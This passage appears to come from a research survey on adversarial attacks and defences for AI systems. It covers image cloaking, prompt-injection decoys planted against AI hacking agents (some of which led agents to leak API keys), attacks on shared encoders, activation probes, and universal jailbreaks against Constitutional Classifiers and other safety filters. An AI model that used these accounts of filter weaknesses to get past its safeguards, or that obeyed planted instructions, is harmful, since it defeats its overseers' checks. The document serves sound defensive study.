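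Their own study tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on works by five historical and five contemporary artists. Paid online raters compared imitations made from protected and unprotected art. For Glaze, raters preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time even when the researchers made no attempt to get around the protection, probably because their training program differed slightly from the one in the original tests. With the researchers' best single method for defeating the protections, the median preference rate was above 40% for each of the three tools. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

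An imitator can also try four methods and keep the best result. For a majority of the artists, the best imitations from Glaze-protected works were at least as good as those from unprotected works. The comparison somewhat favors the imitator, since the imitations from unprotected works came from only one attempt. Protection also varied widely between artists, and artists have no way to check how well it works for them.

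Glaze's designers have questioned whether online raters can judge artistic style. Hönig and colleagues answer that an artist's customers are often not experts either. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools.

The designers also updated Glaze. Version 2.0 still failed against the methods in the study, but version 2.1 protects against those methods. Artists can use it on new works, but copies of older works keep their weaker protection, and a later method may defeat version 2.1 too. Glaze also causes some loss of image quality.

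*Nightshade* (2023) describes altered pictures that corrupt what an image generator learns about particular prompts, so that a company that trains on them without permission gets a worse product. The paper shows that such attacks are feasible and suggests that they could encourage companies to license their training data. The pictures only have to make unlicensed data more expensive or risky than licensed data, even if they don't work against every future model. Whether they do so depends on how cheaply a company can find and discard them.

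### Planted text against AI intruders

An AI agent that breaks into a computer reads what the computer sends back and uses it to choose its next step. The computer's owner can use prompt injection against the agent by planting instructions in that output. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that adds deliberately weak decoy services to a computer. When an agent breaks into one of them, the reply contains instructions that a human operator would not normally see. These can send the agent through an endless series of fake folders or make it give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Gaining access this way raises legal and ethical problems.

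The owner doesn't know which model the attacker uses, so the planted text has to work on many. Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attack programs, running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three very easy training machines, chosen because an agent that quickly finds a real flaw has less reason to try a decoy. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. With it, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, and Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95%. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) later protected all 11 of their test machines with 15 techniques, most of which exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory.

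Newer agents are harder to mislead. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a decoy that adapts its replies to what the agent does. Eight attack programs were each run with two models, three times per model. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy and 38 of 48 with it. In nine runs, the decoy also got an agent to reveal its API key, the credential that gives it access to a paid service. All nine involved two programs running on DeepSeek models, and the smaller DeepSeek model revealed its key twice as often as the larger one. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognized the request as a trap and refused. Another program kept the key where the agent couldn't reach it.

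The difference from Mantis does not cleanly measure progress, because the targets and decoys also differed. Other evidence suggests that agents are getting better at spotting traps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an attack program correctly identified decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19% without them. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most resistant models follow planted instructions if the injection is strong enough.

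*Say Shibboleth* avoids the problem by using decoys that do not require the agent to act against its interests. They offer something the agent wants, such as a password, but first require it to fill in a form or write a short text. The writing style helps identify the underlying model, and the method picked the right one from 15 candidate models at least 90% of the time. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still contained useful evidence. The method does not stop an intrusion, but it lets defenders track an attacker's tools across incidents.

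Moving first is less of a disadvantage for a network owner than for someone who posts a photograph. An attacker can switch to a newer model that ignores the planted text, but the owner can quickly replace that text. An arms race is possible in network defense because the old text no longer matters once it has been replaced.

### When delay or extra cost is enough

A decoy can be useful even if the agent eventually sees through it. Suppose the agent needs 30 minutes to reach a company's customer records, and the security team needs 45 minutes after the first alert to shut it out. A decoy that wastes 20 minutes of the agent's time would save the records, but five minutes would not be enough.

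In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reported tests of nine kinds of decoy against seven models in a cloud network, with a two-hour limit. Together, the decoys cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold, as Townsend reported in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (2026). Tracebit sells this kind of protection. Its results varied by model and by decoy. With all the decoys in place, OpenAI's Astra worked nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives, though part of the extra time came after it had reached a target. A fake security report that labeled real targets as decoys led some agents to avoid those targets, but Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it.

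Extra cost deters some attackers more than others. If a successful attack used to take $2 in model fees, a 23-fold increase brings it to $46. That could make attacks unprofitable for someone who earns a few dollars from each of thousands of small targets, but it would matter little to a gang that expects a large ransom. Pasquini and colleagues made a similar argument about labor in the Mantis paper. They expected attackers to learn to avoid the decoys, but often only by having a person supervise the agent, which makes attacks harder to automate.

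Raising a company's costs does much less to protect people from face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a company could combine an accurate model with one more resistant to protected pictures, without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs. The company can also spread the expense over everyone in its collection, while each user has to protect every picture for as long as their face stays recognizable.

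## Shared features of foundation models as a safeguard and a common weakness

CLIP, the OpenAI image model that researchers used to defeat LowKey, is a component of many other systems. OpenAI trained its encoder, the network that turns a picture into features, on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture's features would be similar to those of its description. Developers building an image application can reuse this encoder instead of training their own. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that answer questions about pictures, use it to convert pictures into features for a language model.

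Suppose three applications share an encoder Φ. Given a picture x, they compute h1(Φ(x)), h2(Φ(x)) and h3(Φ(x)). Developers often leave Φ unchanged and train only the h parts, which can be very small and receive only the features Φ(x). If an attacker alters the picture by a change d that moves Φ(x + d) far from Φ(x), all three applications receive false information, and the attacker doesn't need to know what any of them does.

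The damage can still differ between applications. Suppose the features are three numbers, and an attack changes them from (2, 1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0). An application that relies on the first number fails, while one that uses only the second is unaffected. An attacker who wants to harm every application has to change many of the features.

### One altered image, several failures

Most image encoders are now vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and compute how much weight each square should give to the others, a process called attention. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tested an attack that disturbs both the attention and the final features. The attack uses no labels, captions or knowledge of the application.

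Changing pixels by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 reduced CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 0%. BLIP-2, a captioning system, lost 94% of its score for similarity to human captions. Attacks on DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, made the errors of a system that uses it to estimate distances about three times as large. Another system uses DINOv2 to label every pixel with the object it belongs to, and its overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.42 to 0.008.

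In the pixel-labeling test, the attack made without knowledge of the application did almost as much damage as one designed for that task, which left an overlap of 0.010. For distances, a specialized attack did nearly twice as much damage as the general one.

The attack hardly worked on other encoders. On the version of CLIP it targeted, it kept the right caption or picture from coming first in about 99% of searches. When Silva and colleagues tried the same pictures on two other vision-language models, ALBEF and TCL, and on a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, the success rates were between 2.4% and 10.8%. Another attack, which also altered the text, reached 15.7% at best. The researchers call transfer to other models an open problem.

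A pattern for tissue images, published in October 2025, transferred far better. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of the foundation models that several companies and universities have trained on images of thin tissue slices seen under a microscope. For each model, the researchers trained a small linear classifier to sort features into nine tissue classes. They then computed one universal pattern on a single model, UNI2-h, using 900 images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 20 steps out of 255. The test images came from 50 patients whose tissue the researchers had not used before.

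| Model | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to compute it) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-Gigapath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect on all seven models. The noise was somewhat weaker than the pattern, because uniform random values within 20 steps have a typical size of only 11.5 steps, while many of the pattern's values are at the limit, but that difference could hardly explain a drop of 85 percentage points. On a separate collection with six types of tumor, the pattern still lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

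The pattern may have transferred better because its makers tuned it to avoid quirks of UNI2-h. Without this tuning, it did more harm to UNI2-h and less to the others. The seven models are also similar, since all are vision transformers trained on tissue images. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. The pathology study covers only the classification of small image patches, so the effect on whole-slide diagnosis is unknown. An attacker would also first need a way to alter a laboratory's digital images.

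### A guarantee from a general-purpose denoiser

Models trained for general use can also protect others. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined two existing models into a classifier with a guarantee, without retraining either. The method, called randomized smoothing, has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s.
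2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by restoring noisy pictures.
3. Give the restored picture to an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat this many times with fresh noise, and answer with the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If one treats all the other labels as a single rival, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

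R = s × inverse-normal(pA),

where inverse-normal(pA) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share pA of the curve below it. For pA = 0.9 this is 1.28, so noise of s = 0.5 gives a radius R of about 0.64. If pA is only 0.5, the radius is zero.

The formula describes the worst case. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the noisy copies move with it, and some of them may get a different label. The winning share can fall no lower than normal(inverse-normal(pA) − r/s), where normal(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. In the example, it is at least 74% at a distance of 0.32 and at least 50% at 0.64. This limit holds for every change of that size, so it also holds against an attacker who knows both models completely.

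Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Carlini and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, which makes the guarantee statistical. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same number of copies and allows a 0.1% risk of error. With these settings, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is above about 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2 × s.

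The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the system labeled correctly with a guarantee up to each distance. Without noise, the classifier's accuracy is 88.6%.

| Noise s | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

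More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The 71.1% at a distance of 0.5 was 14 points above the previous record, although earlier researchers had trained models specially for the purpose. At a distance of 3.0, the specialized models did better. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser, given a very noisy picture, adds details of a different object.

More general training improved the denoiser itself. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with noise of s = 0.5, a classifier got 60.1% right when the denoiser had been trained only for that noise level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on a wide range of levels.

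The guarantee covers only small changes. The size of a change is its straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in brightness, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Changing each by one step out of 255 moves the picture by about 1.5, more than twice the guarantee's radius of 0.64. At its limit of 20 steps, the pattern for tissue images could move a picture by about 30. Stickers and rotations usually fall outside the radius too, and the guarantee doesn't apply to jailbreaks written in text. Certifying each picture also takes thousands of passes through both models.

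Later work has improved the method without removing these limits. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that denoised pictures differ systematically from those the classifier learned from. Training the classifier to handle this difference gave new best results on three standard image sets, including ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) no longer uses a single noise level for all pictures, but it still relies on diffusion models. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

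### Hardening one encoder for many systems

Developers can also repair the shared encoder itself. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues trained a replacement for CLIP's encoder that existing systems can use without any retraining. Their method, FARE, looks for a new encoder Φ′ that minimizes the average, over the training pictures, of

the maximum of ‖Φ′(x + d) − Φ(x)‖² over all permitted changes d,

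where Φ is the original encoder and the double bars stand for distance. "No change" is one of the permitted changes, so the new encoder has to give nearly the old features for ordinary pictures. It also has to give nearly the same features when an attacker alters them. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trained the encoder to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly, which distorted features that other applications needed. FARE's training took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

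The researchers tested two versions in LLaVA, one trained against changes of up to 2 brightness steps and one against up to 4. The scores in the table are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The last column gives the success rate of attacks with changes of up to 4 steps, meant to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Ordinary pictures | Attack, 2 steps | Attack, 4 steps | Planted sentence |
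|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 100% |
| FARE, 2 steps | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| FARE, 4 steps | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

The hardened encoder almost eliminates planted sentences, but an attacker who only wants to spoil the answers can still succeed much of the time. Even the stronger version's score drops from 65.0 to 26.3 under such an attack.

The fix also protected against attacks designed for another system. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score on one captioning task from 115.5 to 25.5, because both systems used CLIP's encoder. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same altered pictures, no worse than it did on ordinary pictures with that encoder.

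When a shared model is fixed, the systems built on it also inherit the fix's side effects. Across 13 image collections that the researchers had not used for training, the stronger version lowered CLIP's average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 73.1% to 61.1%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. A company that used CLIP to sort satellite images would get far less accurate results after this update unless it retrained its own part of the system.

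The protection also covers only pictures. In a preliminary test with 40 harmful prompts, LLaVA responded harmfully to 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE when given a picture altered by up to 16 steps. Without any attack, it responded harmfully to 12 and 13 respectively, so most of the harmful responses that remained with FARE came from the language side of the model.

Later researchers have tried to improve on both TeCoA and FARE. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the hardening. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that the main obstacle is compatibility, because an encoder that has to reproduce CLIP's features can become only so robust. They trained LLaVA to work with large encoders that had been adversarially trained from the start on images and text from the web. Under strong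 attacks, this raised captioning scores by 28 points on average and question-answering accuracy by 11.7%, compared with using drop-in replacements for CLIP.

Malik and colleagues found that adversarially training a complete system helped if its encoder was already robust, but made the system do worse on both altered and unaltered pictures if the encoder was ordinary. The strongest protection therefore requires every developer to retrain their own system, which removes the main convenience of a shared fix.

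### Reading a language model's features to detect harmful requests

A language model also computes features that others can reuse. For each token, a word or piece of a word, it produces a long list of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. If x1 to xn are the lists for the n tokens of a request, the probe's score is

f = (1/n) × (w·x1 + w·x2 + … + w·xn),

where w is a list of weights and w·x means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The probe flags the request if 1/(1 + e^(−(f + b))) exceeds a threshold. Developers find w and the constant b from examples labeled harmful or harmless.

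The probe adds little computation because the model computes the features anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts it at less than a ten-thousandth of what another language model would need to check each request. Google has deployed probes in Gemini against cyber misuse, and developers also use them in filters against jailbreaks.

The main difficulty with probes is that they can be inaccurate outside their training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

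The probes had apparently learned the style of the requests. The researchers replaced harmful content with harmless content but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these questions correctly. After a language model rephrased the questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

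Probes work better when their training data is more varied. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained a probe on 12 of 13 collections of requests and tested it on the remaining one. For the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored a harmful request above a harmless one 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. But with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless requests, it caught between 4.9% and 77.7% of harmful ones. Adding a short instruction to classify the request as malicious or benign raised the average detection rate by 19.6 percentage points for Llama and 24.2 for a Gemma model, but by only 4.5 for a Qwen model.

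Other studies support both the promise and the concern. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that probes for prompt injection trained in English also worked in Chinese, and vice versa, and that larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. However, *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can shift the features a probe reads, even when the model still understands the request.

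How a probe combines token scores also matters. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and the surrounding 980 tokens of ordinary program code score −1 each. The whole text averages −0.88, so a probe that averages all the scores treats it as harmless. Kramár and colleagues addressed this with a more complex probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens. They trained both probes without long texts. The table shows the share of harmful cyber requests that each method missed.

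| Type of request | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Hidden in long text | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Disguised by an AI model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The improved probe corrects most of the failures on long texts and known jailbreaks, but it still misses two in five requests that an AI model has disguised.

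Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a probe that catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A probe therefore works best as a first filter. When Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of requests with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

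*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with probes that detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as medical ones. The best probe caught 43% of these conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used clearly improved it, so a company that adopts a general probe has good reason to adjust it to its own users.

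Features can be changed as well as read, so knowing where a model represents refusal can help someone strengthen or weaken it.

### Who has to install the fix

One repair to a shared encoder can protect many systems, but only those whose developers install it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 100% of systems with the old encoder and 0% of those with the new one. If 60% of developers update, the attack still works on the systems of the other 40%, and the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one.

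The publisher of a downloadable encoder can't change the copies that others already have. A hospital that replaces its tissue encoder may have to retrain the classifiers that use it and recheck their accuracy. A replacement that keeps the old features avoids most of this work, but the results for CLIP suggest it would be less robust. Wang and colleagues propose using their tissue pattern in adversarial training but have not tested this. Similar retraining gave an ImageNet network little protection against new patterns.

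Using different encoders limits the damage from any one attack. Attacks on CLIP, for example, transfer only weakly to other models. But each encoder then needs its own repair. Updates are easier when a company runs the model itself. Google can add a better probe to Gemini for all its users at once, while every organization that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to install the probe separately.

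## Universal jailbreaks and the filters built to stop them

Most harmful projects take many steps, so a jailbreak that gets a language model to answer one forbidden question gives an attacker only a small part of what they need. Suppose a project requires correct answers to 40 questions, and an attacker's method gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If the method works 99% of the time, the chance is about 67%. An attacker who recognizes a bad answer can ask again, but someone without scientific training often can't recognize one.

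For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce detailed, specific information. OpenAI gives a similar reason for prioritizing universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity: a serious attack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and finding a separate jailbreak for each turn would make the agent perform worse and cost the attacker far more.

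A universal jailbreak is also easy to pass on. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, compares it to a recipe. If an attacker needs two hours to get each of 40 answers separately, the project takes 80 hours, and the next attacker has to spend about as long on a different project. If the first attacker instead spends those 80 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next one may need only minutes.

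Jailbreaks can transfer between models too. In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that text optimized to jailbreak open-weight models also worked on closed commercial ones.

### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, did not try to make the model itself refuse more reliably. They added two other language models as filters, one for requests and one for answers. They trained these filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in four steps:

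1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not help with. In chemistry, for example, it allows explanations of high-school material and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Language models vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known types of jailbreak. They also invent new attacks.
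4. The developers train the filters on the results, together with a large collection of harmless material.

The input filter reads the request before the model answers. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Filtering the output makes the defense less dependent on the attacker's method, because jailbreaks that look nothing alike as requests produce the same kind of answer when they succeed. Sharma and colleagues report that the output filter stops many common universal jailbreaks, including the optimized text from 2023. An attacker can still try to disguise the answer, so the team also trained the input filter to block requests that set up a code.

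### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who took part tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying (the best estimate is 4,720). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

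One participant's apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a version that refused fewer and needed less computation. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The new filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

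These two sets of results come from different systems: a strict prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours, and a practical version that had faced only automated tests. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions its filters were meant to block. Four people succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A filter that reads the whole exchange

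The input filter checks only the request, and the output filter checks only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two types of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers spread a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, so that the input filter missed it. Others got answers in disguised language that looked innocent unless read with the request. According to Anthropic, government testers in the US and the UK also found universal jailbreaks that used such disguises.

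The disguises make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test where guessing would score about 25%, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

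Their solution was an exchange classifier, a single filter that first checks the request and then checks the answer in batches alongside the request. The existing input filter could do this without special training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two separate filters because a larger model had to read the answers. The researchers then developed two versions that used less compute and had people attack all of them. The table counts attacks that got answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

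| System | Attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Relative cost | Refusals per million ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 360 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 500 |

### How the filters became 40 times cheaper

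In the two-stage system, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong. The first stage can therefore be much less accurate than a filter that makes the final decision.

Suppose checking every exchange with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier uses about a third as much and passes about 10% of exchanges to the larger one, so the total is roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage uses about 77% of that. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous total.

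The two-stage system already used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, so the two savings together come to about 43-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction, part of which comes from newer models and better engineering rather than from the design. The final system uses about 29 times less computation than the two separate filters. If those filters still added 23.7% to the model's computation, as in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

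For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (larger classifier's score).

Combining the probe with the larger classifier works better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks and found that their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers. On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers were not trying to get past a probe, so the 1.4% may not hold against people who are.

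The researchers measured the final refusal rate on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal. Some of those 500 may have been real attacks rather than mistakes. The rate is far below the 0.38 percentage points of 2025, but the new design explains little of the difference. As the table shows, a later version of the old design already refused just 730 requests per million, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one.

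### What testers still got through

In about 1,736 hours of testing the final system, no tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But after 30 hours, one tester found the attack listed in the table, which must have answered six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The attack would meet that definition, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds only if a jailbreak must answer all eight questions.

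The single success is too little evidence to rank the final system above the two-stage one. In 198,000 attempts, testers would have found about 1.7 such attacks at the two-stage system's rate and about 3.7 at the rate for two separate filters. The case for reading the whole exchange is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. Testers found eight attacks in 993,000 attempts on those systems, compared with about 19 expected at the rate for two separate filters. For the last two systems, Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and provided sample questions with grading criteria, which probably made the testers more effective.

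A reward program can also miss weaknesses that other attackers would find. No participant got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier makes no mistake.

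Outside a test, a provider such as OpenAI can ban accounts that repeatedly attempt jailbreaks, but this doesn't stop someone who has learned a working jailbreak from others.

Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, an attacker known as Pliny the Liberator published material obtained from Claude Fable 5 on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the material did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Anthropic later proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to IT Brief, its criteria include how much capability an attacker gains and across how many kinds of task.

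### The UK institute's record

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, though the effort needed had risen sharply for some of them. In two tests of models released six months apart, experts looked for jailbreaks that gave access to help with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

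The increase was uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not reliably safer in a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. It also points out that greater capability can help an attacker, who may be able to talk to the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Filters that use little compute are particularly vulnerable to this. A probe may be less vulnerable because it uses the guarded model's own features.

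Tests in 2026 gave no sign that finding a universal jailbreak had come to take days or weeks. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to OpenAI. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final changes worked because the version OpenAI gave it was misconfigured.

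OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through several rounds of testing and fixes. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. With the filters off, OpenAI's own best universal jailbreak also barely lowered the share of tasks the model solved in a cybersecurity benchmark, from 83.6% to 83.0%. With the filters on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further changes.

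The times of ten minutes, seven hours and six hours do not form a trend, because the first two concern biology and the third concerns cybersecurity, which companies find harder to filter. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could also see the exact wording of the rules, the monitor's reasoning and its decisions as it made them, none of which real attackers have. But the results show that a skilled team with good access could still break a leading model's safeguards within a working day.

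The newest results are better for the defender. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, credits new training methods with making the model much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% and Sol resisted 5.8%. For cybersecurity, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own search for new methods found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them.

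### How general the protection is

These filters work against different styles of attack because they check for forbidden content as well as known tricks. Developers don't need to write a new rule for every jailbreak, though they do have to retrain the filters when attackers find a new way to hide the content.

The filters are much less general across types of harm. Cunningham and colleagues trained and tested theirs on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results don't measure how well the filters work against fraud, for example. Developers can write rules for another subject and generate new training data, but the new filter may not work as well. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design for biology and cybersecurity in its GPT-5.6 models. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.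 Anthropic published a list of which cyber harms Claude Fable 5's filters are and are not designed to prevent.

Whether a filter can work across models depends on its type. A separate classifier reads only text, so a developer can use the same one with different models. A probe depends on the features of one model, and OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each. Developers can still reuse the written rules and much of the training data, which makes a probe for a new model easier to build than a filter for an unfamiliar type of harm.

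These filters work only if the developer controls access to the model, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch off any separate filter.

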